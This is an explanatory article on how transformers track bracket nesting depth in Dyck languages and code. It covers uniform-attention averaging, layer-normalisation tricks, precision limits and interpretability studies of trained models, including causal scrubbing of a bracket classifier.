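# How transformers track bracket nesting depth in code and Dyck languages

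## What must a model keep track of to close a bracket?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In program code, many tokens are brackets. Each opening bracket must be closed later by one of the same type, and the pairs must nest without crossing. A single mistake usually stops the code from running. Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all current language models, follow these rules well enough to write working programs. They learned to do this in training, since nobody programmed a bracket counter into them. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside trained networks, have examined small transformers to find out how they do it. Some of these models learned from Python code, others from artificial languages that consist only of brackets.

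### Depth and the Dyck languages

An *opener* is a bracket that opens a pair, and a *closer* is one that closes it. The *nesting depth* at a position is the number of openers up to that position minus the number of closers. In a correctly nested string, this is the number of brackets still open.

A formal language is a set of strings, and *Dyck-k* is the set of all correctly nested strings over k types of bracket. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual recursive definition, in which a valid string is either empty or consists of an opener, a valid string, the closer of the same type, and another valid string. *Dyck-(k, D)* keeps only the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds D. Real sentences have a similar limit, since clauses embedded in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three deep.

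The textbook way to check a string uses a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end only. Each opener goes on top of the stack. Each closer removes the top item, which must be of the same type. The depth is the height of the stack, and the *stack top* is the most recent opener not yet closed. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, use the string `([{}])` as their example, and it runs like this:

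| Token | Depth after it | Open brackets, oldest first | Stack top | Legal next closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `([` | `[` | `]` |
| `{` | 3 | `([{` | `{` | `}` |
| `}` | 2 | `([` | `[` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | none | none | none |

However many types there are, no position ever has more than one legal closer.

### Counting and matching

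Closing a bracket involves counting how many brackets are open and matching the next closer to its opener. The opener determines what type the closer must be.

With one bracket type, counting is enough. A counter that adds one at each opener and subtracts one at each closer runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0 on `(()())`. A string is valid in Dyck-1 exactly when the count never drops below zero and ends at zero, as it does here. Ending at zero is not sufficient by itself, because `())(` also ends at zero but passes through −1. A closer is legal whenever the count is above zero, and the string may end whenever the count is zero.

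A single depth counter is not enough when there are two types of bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contrasts `[()]`, which is valid, with `([)]`, which is not. The counter runs 1, 2, 1, 0 on both. Separate counters for each type also fail to reject `([)]`. The round count runs 1, 1, 0, 0 and the square count runs 0, 1, 1, 0, so neither goes negative and both end at zero. A model that predicts the next token has this problem after only two brackets. One round and one square bracket are open after both `([` and `[(`, but the only legal closer is `]` in the first case and `)` in the second, because the brackets opened in a different order.

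Storing the order of open brackets takes more memory than counting them. Sharma and colleagues train models on Dyck-(20, 10), which has 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. A counter for that language needs only the numbers 0 to 10, but a full stack can have 20¹⁰ different contents, about ten trillion. A recurrent network, which reads a string from left to right with a fixed-size memory, has to store the stack's contents in that memory. Yao and colleagues cite a proof that the memory must grow at least in proportion to D log k, where D is the maximum depth and k is the number of bracket types.

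A transformer doesn't need to store the stack, because it can access every earlier token at every step. It can search those tokens for the opener at the top of the stack. Depth helps with this search, since the top of the stack is always the most recent opener that raised the depth to its current value. Counting depth is therefore enough to solve Dyck-1, and it can also help match brackets in Dyck languages with more than one bracket type.

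### One closing bracket or two

Python code poses both problems. After `f([a, b` the next closers must be `]` and then `)`, and that is matching. But code contains pure counting problems as well, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, built a test around one of them. The model receives an unfinished list and has to choose between a single closing bracket, `]`, and a double one, `]]`. Two inputs of this kind are:

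`row = [a, b`

`grid = [ [a, b], [c, d`

In the flat list, the depth at the last token is 1, and the right answer is `]`. In the list of lists, three openers and one closer leave a depth of 2, and the right answer is `]]`. Every bracket is square, so the model only has to determine whether the depth is 1 or 2, not which type of bracket to close.

A programmer could also close only the inner list and go on to a third row, which would make `]` a reasonable continuation of the second line. The tokeniser, which cuts text into tokens, mostly removes this ambiguity because it treats a closing bracket plus a comma as one token, so a bare `]` is unlikely to end any row but the last. The circuit that Gao and colleagues traced for the task relies on an attention head that averages an "open bracket" signal over the context.

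In another of their tasks, the model must choose between a colon and a comma according to whether the text is inside a dictionary or a list. The type of the enclosing bracket determines the answer, and depth is irrelevant, unlike in matching.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and then updates the vectors layer by layer. Much of the work on circuits has adopted the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), in which each token position has a *residual stream*. This is a vector that starts as the embedding, and every layer adds its output to it. Later layers read from this sum, so what one layer writes stays available to all the layers above it unless one of them cancels it. Each coordinate of the vector is called a *channel*. Most of Gao and colleagues' models have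 2,048 channels in the residual stream, while Sharma and colleagues' bracket models have 16 to 64. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the current position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has an attention block and an MLP block. The attention block consists of one or more *heads*, and heads are the only components that move information between positions. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three short vectors: a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To produce its output at the current position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at each visible position j, which gives a score sⱼ (models usually divide it by a constant). The *softmax* function then turns the n scores into positive weights that add up to one:

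wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The head multiplies each value by its weight, sums the results, and adds a linear transformation of the sum to the residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine how much of the information in each position's value goes into the sum. If three positions have scores of 0, 0 and 2, their weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, so the sum is mostly the third position's value. If all n scores are equal, each position has weight 1/n and the sum is a plain average of the values.

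Models that write from left to right use *causal masking*, which gives zero weight to every position after the current one. Apart from the mask, the attention sum ignores order. Shuffling the earlier tokens doesn't change a first-layer head's output unless the embeddings also carry a position encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands. Ignoring order suits counting brackets but hinders matching them. Yao and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Bhattamishra and colleagues that a softmax-attention network with masking but no position encodings can solve Dyck-1 but not Dyck-2. That proof applies only to the architecture it assumes. Yao and colleagues add a position encoding, cap the depth, and prove that two layers are then enough for any number of bracket types. Most of the Python models of Gao and colleagues have no position encoding.

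The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately, so it has no direct access to other tokens. It multiplies the vector at that position by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to get the activations of its *neurons*, and adds a weighted combination of those activations to the residual stream. This can turn a graded quantity, such as an estimate of depth, into a nearly binary one.

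Attention sinks also matter for brackets. Softmax weights add up to one even when no earlier token is relevant, and in many trained models the surplus falls on the first token of the text, which is called an *attention sink*. The same name is used for a deliberate remedy, a learned number b for each head that adds exp(b) to the softmax denominator but adds no value vector to the output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash among the models with such a term. The two kinds can coexist. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a trial in which the learned term absorbed much of the attention in some heads while the first token continued to receive it in others.

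The bracket work relies on the learned term b, which Gao and colleagues included in some of their models. They found that it made attention circuits cleaner with little increase in prediction error. The term lets a head give almost no weight to any visible token. With one visible token and b = 4, a score of 0 gives that token a weight of about 0.02, and a score of 8 gives it a weight of about 0.98.

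### Circuits, ablations and probes

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's parts, and the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. The parts may be whole heads and MLP blocks or, as in Gao and colleagues' work, single neurons and channels. A circuit is *faithful* if it gives the same answers as the full model and computes them in the same way.

In an *ablation*, experimenters replace the activation of one part of a network with zero or with its average, then measure how far performance falls. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that zeros can push a network into states that natural inputs would not produce, in which case the drop in performance is poor evidence of what the part normally does. Gao and colleagues use averages over the training data, but acknowledge that this is also an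 imperfect test of faithfulness.

The standard evidence for a circuit is that ablating it ruins performance on the task while ablating the rest of the model does not, but this evidence can mislead. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five language models. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more, depending on the extraction method, than ablating a different task's circuit. A circuit that is necessary for a bracket task may therefore not be specific to brackets. Circuits made up of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, though few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next.

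A *probe* is a simple model, often linear, that researchers train to predict a quantity such as depth from a network's activations. If it predicts well on strings it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about that quantity. Testing whether the network uses that information requires an intervention such as an ablation.

### Why researchers use brackets

Probes and ablations both need correct answers to check against. Ordinary text rarely provides them, since nobody can state the correct internal state of a reader halfway through an English sentence. For a bracket string, a few lines of code can compute the depth, the top of the stack and the legal closing bracket at every position. A depth probe therefore has exact labels, and we can tell without a judgement call when an ablation makes a model write the wrong closing bracket.

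Researchers also control the strings. Sharma and colleagues trained on 10,000 generated sequences, held back another 1,000 for testing, and made further test sets with sequences longer or deeper than any in training. This control lets them measure *length generalisation* (correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in the training data) without wondering whether the longer inputs differ in some other way.

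Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that every context-free language, the class that linguists and compiler writers use to describe nested structure, can be produced by intersecting some Dyck-k with a regular language (one that a machine with finite memory can recognise) and then relabelling the symbols. Python code, unlike a Dyck language, can contain brackets that do not count towards the nesting because they are inside a comment or a quoted string. Counting every bracket character can therefore give the wrong depth, so the true depth has to come from a parser.

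## How can an attention head measure depth by averaging?

Nesting depth is a running sum over the tokens, but an attention head with equal scores outputs an average. Its output is therefore the depth divided by the number of tokens it averages over, and most of the difficulty comes from that division.

### Depth divided by position

Suppose that one channel of the token embeddings holds +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, and that the head copies this channel into its values. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a collection of hand-built transformer components, make the scores equal by setting the query and key matrices to zero. With causal masking, each of the t tokens visible at position t then has a weight of 1/t. This is *uniform attention*, and the head's output is

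(v₁ + v₂ + … + vₜ) / t = (openers − closers) / t = dₜ / t

where vⱼ is the value at position j and dₜ is the depth at position t. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, had already used such a head, with only the keys at zero, and described its output as the ratio of depth to length.

On the string `(()(` the head gives these outputs:

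| Position t | Token | Value | Depth d | Output d/t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | `(` | +1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | `)` | −1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | `(` | +1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The output is 1 at the first two positions, although the depth is 1 at the first and 2 at the second. Positions 1 and 3 have the same depth but different outputs. So an MLP that receives only this number can't compute the depth. The number is the surplus of openers divided by the number of tokens so far. A depth of 2 gives an output of 1 after two tokens and 0.02 after a hundred.

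Without the causal mask, every position would receive the average over the whole string, and a model without position encodings could not tell `()` from `)(`. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) studies unmasked transformers of this kind and defines a counting property as one that no reordering of the string can change. Validity in Dyck-1 is not a counting property in that sense, because it depends on the count at every prefix.

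### What the raw average settles

Dividing by a positive number doesn't change whether a value is positive, negative or zero. The output is therefore positive when brackets are open, zero when none are, and negative when there have been more closing brackets than opening ones. This is enough for Dyck-1, where the legal next tokens depend only on whether the count is above zero.

Bhattamishra and colleagues detect the sign of d/t with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. They embed an opener as (+1, −1) and a closer as (−1, +1), so the head outputs the pair (d/t, −d/t). After the ReLU, the first number is nonzero if openers outnumber closers, and the second is nonzero if closers outnumber openers. A string is valid if the second number stays at zero throughout and both are zero at the end. With k bracket types, they use k such pairs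 of channels in the same head. These pairs act as k independent counters, so the method still accepts `([)]`.

To check whether the whole string is valid, the model must combine the violations from all positions. In Yang and colleagues' construction, the MLP in the first layer computes an error, ReLU(−d/t), which is positive only where the depth d is below zero. A uniform head in the second layer then averages the errors. For the invalid string `())(`, the first head outputs 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, the errors are 0, 0, 1/3 and 0, and the second head outputs 1/12 at the last position. The final depth is zero, as in a valid string, but the nonzero average shows that a closing bracket came too early.

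The same test can take the form of a program. C-RASP is a small programming language that Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024 and that compiles into causal transformers with softmax attention. As Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, describe it, each position holds true-or-false values and whole-number counts, and only one operation moves information between positions. That operation counts how many positions so far satisfy a condition. With it, a program for Dyck-1 takes five lines:

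```
opens(i)  = number of j ≤ i with an opener at j
closes(i) = number of j ≤ i with a closer at j
bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
errors(i) = number of j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
valid(i)  = errors(i) = 0 and opens(i) = closes(i)
```

For the string `())(`, the values of `opens` are 1, 1, 1, 2 and the values of `closes` are 0, 1, 2, 2. `closes` exceeds `opens` only at position 3, so `errors` is 1 at the end and the program rejects the string, even though the final counts are equal.

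Each counting line compiles to one uniform head, which returns the fraction of positions counted instead of the count itself. Comparisons are still correct because both fractions have the same denominator. The program is thus the same algorithm as the two-layer construction, except that it averages openers and closers separately instead of taking one signed average. Sälzer and colleagues prove that C-RASP can express only linear counting properties, meaning comparisons between weighted sums of counts. Depth is such a sum, so the restriction doesn't matter here. Compiling the program shows that suitable weights exist, but Altabaa and colleagues point out that training isn't guaranteed to find them.

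### Averaging openers alone

A head could also average a signal that is 1 at openers and 0 everywhere else. In a string made only of brackets, this loses nothing. If O is the number of openers, there are t − O closers, and the depth is O − (t − O) = 2O − t. Dividing by t gives

d/t = 2 × (O/t) − 1

so the MLP can turn the share of openers into the signed average by doubling it and subtracting 1. Brackets are open exactly when more than half the tokens are openers.

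Most tokens in program code are not brackets, and there the formula fails. Treat every character in these two fragments as one token:

`[[a,b`

`[a][b`

Suppose two sequences each have five tokens and two openers, but the second also has one closer. Their depths are 2 and 1. An average of openers gives 2/5 for both, while a signed average, which counts openers as +1, closers as −1 and other tokens as 0, gives 2/5 and 1/5. The difference between the two averages is always the share of tokens that are closers. The average of openers measures only how frequent openers are, so once an opener has appeared it stays above zero, even after every bracket has closed.

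The share of openers can still be a good guide to nesting. In a list of short rows such as `[[a],[b],[c],…`, each new row adds four tokens, one of them an opener, so the share settles near a quarter however long the list grows. With nine rows closed and a tenth one open, 11 of the 39 tokens are openers, a share of 0.28, while the signed average is only 2/39, or 0.05. In a flat list of 20 items, 1 token in 40 is an opener. If the model can't correct for length, an average of openers therefore separates long nested lists from long flat ones more reliably than the signed average does. But this separation depends on how people usually write nested lists. A flat list that follows several short, closed lists also has many openers before it.

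### Getting the depth back

To recover the depth d from d/t, a model needs some measure of t. The most convenient is 1/t, which the model can get in several ways.

One way to provide position information is a start token, a special symbol placed before the text. A uniform head whose value is 1 at the start token and 0 at all others outputs 1/(t + 1) after t further tokens. If the start token has the value 0 in the depth channel, the depth average becomes d/(t + 1), so both outputs have the same denominator. A position encoding can also supply 1/t directly. Yang and colleagues show that even an encoding that alternates between −1 and +1 is enough. If its sign is flipped so that it begins with +1, a uniform head that averages it outputs 1 at the first position and at most 1/3 at every later one. An MLP can use this difference to mark the first token, which then serves as the start token.

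Yao and colleagues encode each position t as t/n, where n is the length of the input, but they also need 1/t. They say an extra position encoding or an extra head can supply it. In the appendix, they describe such a head but give every token the value 1. This must be a slip, because an average of ones is 1 at every position. The head works if the start token has the value 1 and all other tokens have the value 0.

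With both d/t and 1/t at hand, the depth is their ratio, but a ReLU MLP can't divide one activation by another exactly. For many purposes it doesn't have to. Comparisons need only subtraction, and Yang and colleagues give a general recipe for them that uses fixed weights. Applied to the question of whether the depth is at least 2, it becomes

ReLU(d/t − 1/t) − ReLU(d/t − 2/t)

At depth 1 or less, both terms are zero. At depth 2, the first term is 1/t and the second is zero, and at any greater depth the difference is still 1/t. The answer is correct at every length, but the value that means "yes", 1/t, shrinks as t grows.

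Normalisation removes the fading. Most transformers contain *layer normalisation*, which subtracts from a vector the mean of its coordinates and divides the result by their standard deviation. Multiplying the whole vector by a positive constant therefore has no effect on the outcome, and 1/t is such a constant. Yang and colleagues describe a trick that uses this, the *layer-norm hash*. The network arranges its two numbers, with their negatives, as (d/t, 1/t, −d/t, −1/t). The mean is zero, and normalisation gives

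√(2 / (d² + 1)) × (d, 1, −d, −1)

in which t no longer appears. For depth 2 at position 4 the input is (0.5, 0.25, −0.5, −0.25), and at position 100 it is (0.02, 0.01, −0.02, −0.01). Both come out as about (1.26, 0.63, −1.26, −0.63). Depth 1 gives (1, 1, −1, −1) at any position.

The first layer in the two-layer network of Yao and colleagues works in the same way, with a code suited to a language whose depth never exceeds D. The layer's uniform head computes d/t. From d/t and 1/t the MLP forms the pair d/t and (D + 2 − d)/t, and normalisation scales the pair to a fixed length. The result is a point on a quarter circle at the angle

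θ(d) = arctan(d / (D + 2 − d))

and the layer stores its coordinates, (cos θ, sin θ), as the code for depth d. With D = 10, depth 0 becomes (1, 0), depth 1 becomes (0.996, 0.091) and depth 2 becomes (0.981, 0.196).

A code of this form is useful because attention compares vectors by their dot product. If each token stored its depth as a plain number, a query of 2 would score 4 against a key of 2 and 10 against a key of 5, so the head would attend more to the deepest token than to the one at the right depth. Two points on the unit circle have a dot product of 1 if they coincide and less than 1 otherwise. Yao and colleagues prove that codes for different depths have a dot product below 1 − 1/(10D²). For D = 10 the bound is 0.999, and the closest pair, depths 0 and 1, has a dot product of 0.996. The second layer uses the codes to find the opener that the next closer must match. Friedman, Lampinen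 and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer models on Dyck-(20, 10) and found that the layers had similar roles, with broad first-layer attention that computes depth.

Yao and colleagues also give a version for unlimited depth, which replaces D with n. The guaranteed margin shrinks to 1/(10n²), and the network must receive n as part of its input. They doubt that a model would learn this version in practice.

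Two features of real models complicate the use of normalisation. First, standard layer normalisation acts on the whole residual stream, so whatever else is stored there affects the scale of the depth code. Yang and colleagues avoid this by changing the usual architecture, adding a linear map that selects the relevant channels before normalisation. Second, real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the length of the hash depend on t again. With a constant of 10⁻⁵, a common setting, the hash for depth 1 at position 1,000 has only 30% of its proper length, though its direction is still right. A model can delay the problem to later positions by using values larger than 1.

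### How the gap shrinks with length

In code, the outputs for neighbouring depths d and d + 1 differ by 1/t at position t. Strings made only of brackets are slightly easier because the gap is 2/t. Their depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, so only every second depth can occur at a given position. In both cases, the signal shrinks as more tokens enter the average. This effect is called *context dilution*, and it puts demands on the precision of the numbers, the size of the weights and the evenness of the attention.

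To store every value from −1 to 1 in steps of 1/t, a number format needs 2t + 1 levels:

| Position t | Gap 1/t | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 21 |

Each doubling of the length requires one more bit of precision. Bhattamishra and colleagues state that with r bits, their construction works up to lengths exponential in r. This is a mild requirement, and floating-point formats make it milder for shallow nesting because they keep small numbers to a fixed relative accuracy, and 2/t is twice 1/t at any length. Precision becomes a problem when a layer adds the average to a channel that already holds a larger number. Between 1 and 2, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can only represent multiples of 1/128. If the channel holds a number in that range, some neighbouring depths become indistinguishable after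 position 128.

Weights have to grow much faster than the number of bits. A ReLU network can't jump from 0 to 1, so it approximates a yes-or-no test with a ramp, which must be narrow enough to fit into the gap. Yang and colleagues need a ramp of width 1/n for the final depth and one of width 1/n² for the error signal to make their Dyck-1 construction give a single 0-or-1 answer for strings of up to n tokens. The second ramp is narrower because the second head has averaged the errors again. For n = 100, the slopes are 100 and 10,000. The weights can stay the same for all lengths only if the comparison with zero happens outside the network.

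This effect also occurs outside bracket counting. Yang and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that changing one input token changes any output of a transformer by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the input length. The proof covers any transformer with bounded position encodings whose position-wise parts can't amplify small differences without limit. Layer normalisation meets this condition unless the small constant added to the variance is exactly zero.

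Attention also has to be very even. Suppose a trained head gives each opener 1% more weight than 1/t and each closer 1% less. On a balanced string of 100 brackets, the openers contribute 0.505 and the closers −0.495, so the output is 0.01. That equals 1/100, the value for a depth of 1, although the true depth is 0. At 1,000 brackets, the same bias amounts to a depth of 10.

A model that never computes 1/t can still use the average if its inputs are all of similar length. Suppose it uses a fixed threshold to separate depth 1 from depth 2. Depth 1 produces its largest output, 1/t, on the shortest input, and depth 2 produces its smallest, 2/t, on the longest. A threshold fits between them only if the longest input is less than twice as long as the shortest, so one threshold can handle inputs of 10 to 19 tokens, but not 10 to 20. A threshold can separate depth d from d + 1 only if the ratio of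 longest to shortest is below (d + 1)/d. For depths 9 and 10, the longest input must be less than about 11% longer than the shortest.

A learned attention sink widens this range. If all the scores are zero and the sink adds exp(b) to the softmax denominator, the output is d / (t + exp(b)). While t is small compared with exp(b), the denominator hardly changes and the output is nearly proportional to depth. With b = 4, exp(b) is about 55, and a fixed threshold can separate depths 1 and 2 as long as the longest input has fewer than 2n + 55 tokens, where n is the length of the shortest. If the shortest input has 10 tokens, the longest can have 74, compared with 19 without the sink. The sink also weakens the signal, reducing the output for depth 1 at position 10 from 0.1 to 0.015.

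Bounded depth also allows a method without averaging. Yang and colleagues build a network for Dyck-(1, 2), with one bracket type and a maximum depth of 2, that cancels matching pairs from the inside out. It uses *hard attention*, in which a head puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. In `(())(()())`, the first step marks every opener directly followed by a closer, along with that closer. The unmarked brackets form `()()`. In the second step, heads find the nearest unmarked brackets on both sides of each unmarked bracket, and the network marks the pairs that match. It accepts the string if nothing remains unmarked. The method extends to k bracket types, but each additional level of depth needs another round of layers, whereas the averaging construction needs two layers for any depth. It also requires heads that attend to later tokens, which causal masking prevents. The method still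 needs precision, because the heads find the nearest neighbour by comparing positions that differ by 1/n. Yao and colleagues prove that no hard-attention network can recognise Dyck-(k, 2) if its precision grows more slowly than log n.

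## Do models trained on one bracket type learn to count this way?

Hand-built weights show that a transformer could count by averaging, but a trained model might use another method. The best languages for checking this are those that require only counting, such as Dyck-1 and *Shuffle-k*. A Shuffle-k string interleaves k valid Dyck-1 strings, each with its own bracket type, in any way. Each type must balance on its own, but pairs of different types may cross, so `([)]` is valid in Shuffle-2 but invalid in Dyck-2. A model of Shuffle-k needs k separate counters and no record of the order in which the brackets opened.

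### Attention output that follows depth over length

In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers on both languages. For Dyck-1 and Shuffle-2 they used 10,000 valid strings of 2 to 50 brackets. After every token, the model had to output the set of characters that could legally come next, and a test string counted as correct only if this set was right at every position. The models had up to four layers, up to four heads per layer and at most 32 channels. On new strings of the training lengths, every variant scored 100%, and one layer with one head was enough. The variant with causal masking but no position encoding performed best on longer Shuffle strings.

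The researchers then examined the smallest Shuffle-2 model that generalised well, which had 8 channels. Its attention weights were nearly uniform, and its value vectors for an opener and the matching closer had opposite signs and similar sizes. Different channels of the attention output tracked the ratio of depth to length for the two bracket types, with a correlation of about 0.99. A Shuffle-4 model showed the same pattern.

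The correlation is the weakest of these findings, because small deviations matter most near depth zero, where they can flip the sign. The weights are better evidence, because a head that spreads its attention evenly over values of +v and −v can hardly output anything except a multiple of d/t. The researchers did not ablate the head, but an ablation would add little in a model with one layer and one head, since information about the count can reach the current position only through that head. The measurements stop at the attention output, so they don't show how the MLP turns the average into a decision.

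They found a small variation on the method in a third language, Boolean expressions with the operator written first, such as `∧ ~ 0 1`. The counter holds the number of arguments still missing. An operator with r arguments fills one gap and opens r new ones, so it adds r − 1, while each 0 or 1 subtracts 1. The hand-built version uses these numbers as values, so a one-argument operator has a value of zero. In the trained model, the value for a three-argument operator was almost three times the value for a one-argument operator, so the values seem to follow r instead of r − 1. This doesn't affect the count, because the average of r is always exactly 1 more than the average of r − 1, and an MLP can subtract that 1.

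These experiments don't fully support the claim Yang and colleagues cite them for, that transformers learn to simulate the two-layer Dyck-1 algorithm when trained on data. All the strings were valid, so the count never fell below zero and the models never had to detect an error and remember it until the end. The models learned the average that the first layer computes, but their task didn't require them to learn the second layer.

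### Depth limits and the start token

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained models on Dyck-1 with a maximum depth. This adds one requirement, since an opener is illegal once the string has reached the limit. The averaging account predicts trouble here. On `((((` the signed average is 1 at every position, so a model with masking alone can't distinguish the second opener from the fourth. The share of strings correct at the training lengths (2 to 100 brackets) bears this out:

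| Maximum depth | Masking only | With position encodings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 74.6% |
| 3 | 16.2% | 80.9% |
| 4 | 36.9% | 90.2% |
| 12 | 16.5% | 95.8% |

LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, scored 100% in all four cases. The 2020 conclusion was that transformers need position encodings for these languages.

Later work shows that a start token can serve this purpose. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small transformers on the same languages with a start token before each string, and converted the trained networks into short programs. Their method first rewrites each network as a long program whose variables are tokens, positions and averages of them, which requires replacing layer normalisation with a linear map. It then deletes every part that the output doesn't depend on and, where possible,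 replaces learned matrices with simple operations such as "copy". The researchers accept a program if its predictions match the network's at every position on at least 90% of test strings.

For a maximum depth of 4, the resulting program has four lines. The first takes a uniform average of the tokens so far, which gives the shares of openers, closers and start tokens. The second applies a threshold function to the three shares, and the last two turn the result into predictions. From the function's behaviour on sample inputs, the researchers read off three rules:

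- An opener is legal if the share of openers minus the share of closers is less than four times the share of start tokens.
- A closer is legal if openers outnumber closers.
- The string may end if the two are equal.

The share of start tokens is 1/(t + 1) after t brackets, so it indicates length, which a plain average doesn't. After three openers, the shares are 3/4 for openers and 1/4 for the start token. Since 3/4 is less than 4 × 1/4, another opener is legal. After four openers, the shares are 4/5 and 1/5. Since 4/5 equals 4 × 1/5, another opener is illegal. The network also had position encodings, but the program doesn't use them.

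The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 are more complicated, because their heads give openers and closers different weights. Uniform attention is the simplest way to count. Uneven attention can miscount badly, but it also works if the bias is constant and later weights correct for it. Suppose a head weights each opener twice as heavily as each closer. With O openers, C closers and a total weight of Z, its output contains 2O/Z and C/Z. An MLP can still test whether O is greater than C by comparing the first number with twice the second, because Z cancels out.

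These results describe successful models, since Huang and colleagues kept the network for each language that did best on strings longer than those in training. They found a network that generalised to longer strings for fourteen of their formal languages, and the method produced a program for nine. It failed for a maximum depth of 3, where they could not replace layer normalisation without changing the network's behaviour.

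Another of the 2020 languages adds a reset symbol, `#`, to Dyck-1, and everything before the symbol stops counting. One-layer models got 45.1% of strings right with masking alone and 55.8% with position encodings, while two-layer models got 100%. A start token doesn't remove the one-layer limit, because `#` looks the same to a first-layer head whatever came before it. Moving `#` from the front of an unbalanced stretch to its end changes the right answer but not a masked average over the whole string. In a two-layer model, the first layer can store the balance so far at the position of `#`, and the second layer can use it to cancel the earlier brackets. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not check whether their models did this.

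### A classifier that has to find errors

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research analysed a transformer trained to classify complete strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. It had three layers with two heads each and no causal mask, and it gave its answer at a start token in front of the string. It classified 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly. Unlike the next-character models, it had to handle invalid strings, so it needed to check both Dyck-1 conditions, a total of zero and a running count that never goes negative.

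The researchers' explanation begins with a first-layer head that, at each position, attends roughly equally to that position and all later ones. The vectors it writes for openers and closers point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.995), so its output encodes p, the share of openers from the current position to the end of the string. The head effectively processes the string from right to left, probably because the network produces its answer at the left end.

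Read from the right, a balanced string never has more openers than closers, so p must not exceed 0.5 anywhere. At the first bracket p covers the whole string, and there it must be exactly 0.5. For the invalid string `())(`, the values are:

| Position | From here to the end | p | At most 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `())(` | 1/2 | yes |
| 2 | `))(` | 1/3 | yes |
| 3 | `)(` | 1/2 | yes |
| 4 | `(` | 1 | no |

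The MLPs of the first two layers turn p into yes-or-no signals. Two heads, one in the second layer and one in the third, then copy the result of the total test from the first bracket to the start token. The other third-layer head checks the running count by attending to positions where that count fails its test. By concentrating on failures, this head avoids the second dilution in the hand-built network, which averages its errors.

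The first head's attention is not perfectly even, because some of it leaks to earlier brackets. The researchers proved that this leak can't change the result for any string whose total is zero. Half the brackets in such a string are openers, so if the share of openers from some position onwards is above 0.5, the share before that position must be below 0.5. Including the earlier part pulls the head's average towards 0.5, but the average stays above 0.5 as long as each earlier bracket gets less weight than each later one. At position 4 of `())(`, the later part has a share of 1 and the earlier part a share of 1/3. Even with half of the attention on the earlier part, the head's average is 0.67.

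If the total is not zero, the leak can hide a failure. This happened in the third-layer head, which often missed strings that ended in an opener after a long surplus of closers. These strings also fail the total test, so the other heads could still reject them.

### How much of the classifier this explains

Redwood tested the account with a method from *Causal Scrubbing*. In this method, an explanation is a claim about what information each part of a network carries. If a head carries only the result of the total test, its activation on one string should be interchangeable with its activation on any other string with the same result. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps at random, puts activations from arbitrary strings into the parts that are unimportant under the explanation, and measures the network's loss (its average prediction error). An explanation scores 100% if the loss doesn't change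 and 0% if it rises to the level of randomly shuffled answers.

The researchers tested these versions, among others:

| Explanation | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |
| A. Two heads carry the total test, one the running-count test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| B. As A, but the two heads also check that the string starts with an opener | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
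| C. As B, and the two heads get the total from the averaging head at the first bracket | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| D. As C, with p stored along a single direction | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| E. As B, with a separate running-count test at each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| F. As E, with p corrected for the leak | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| G. D and F combined | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

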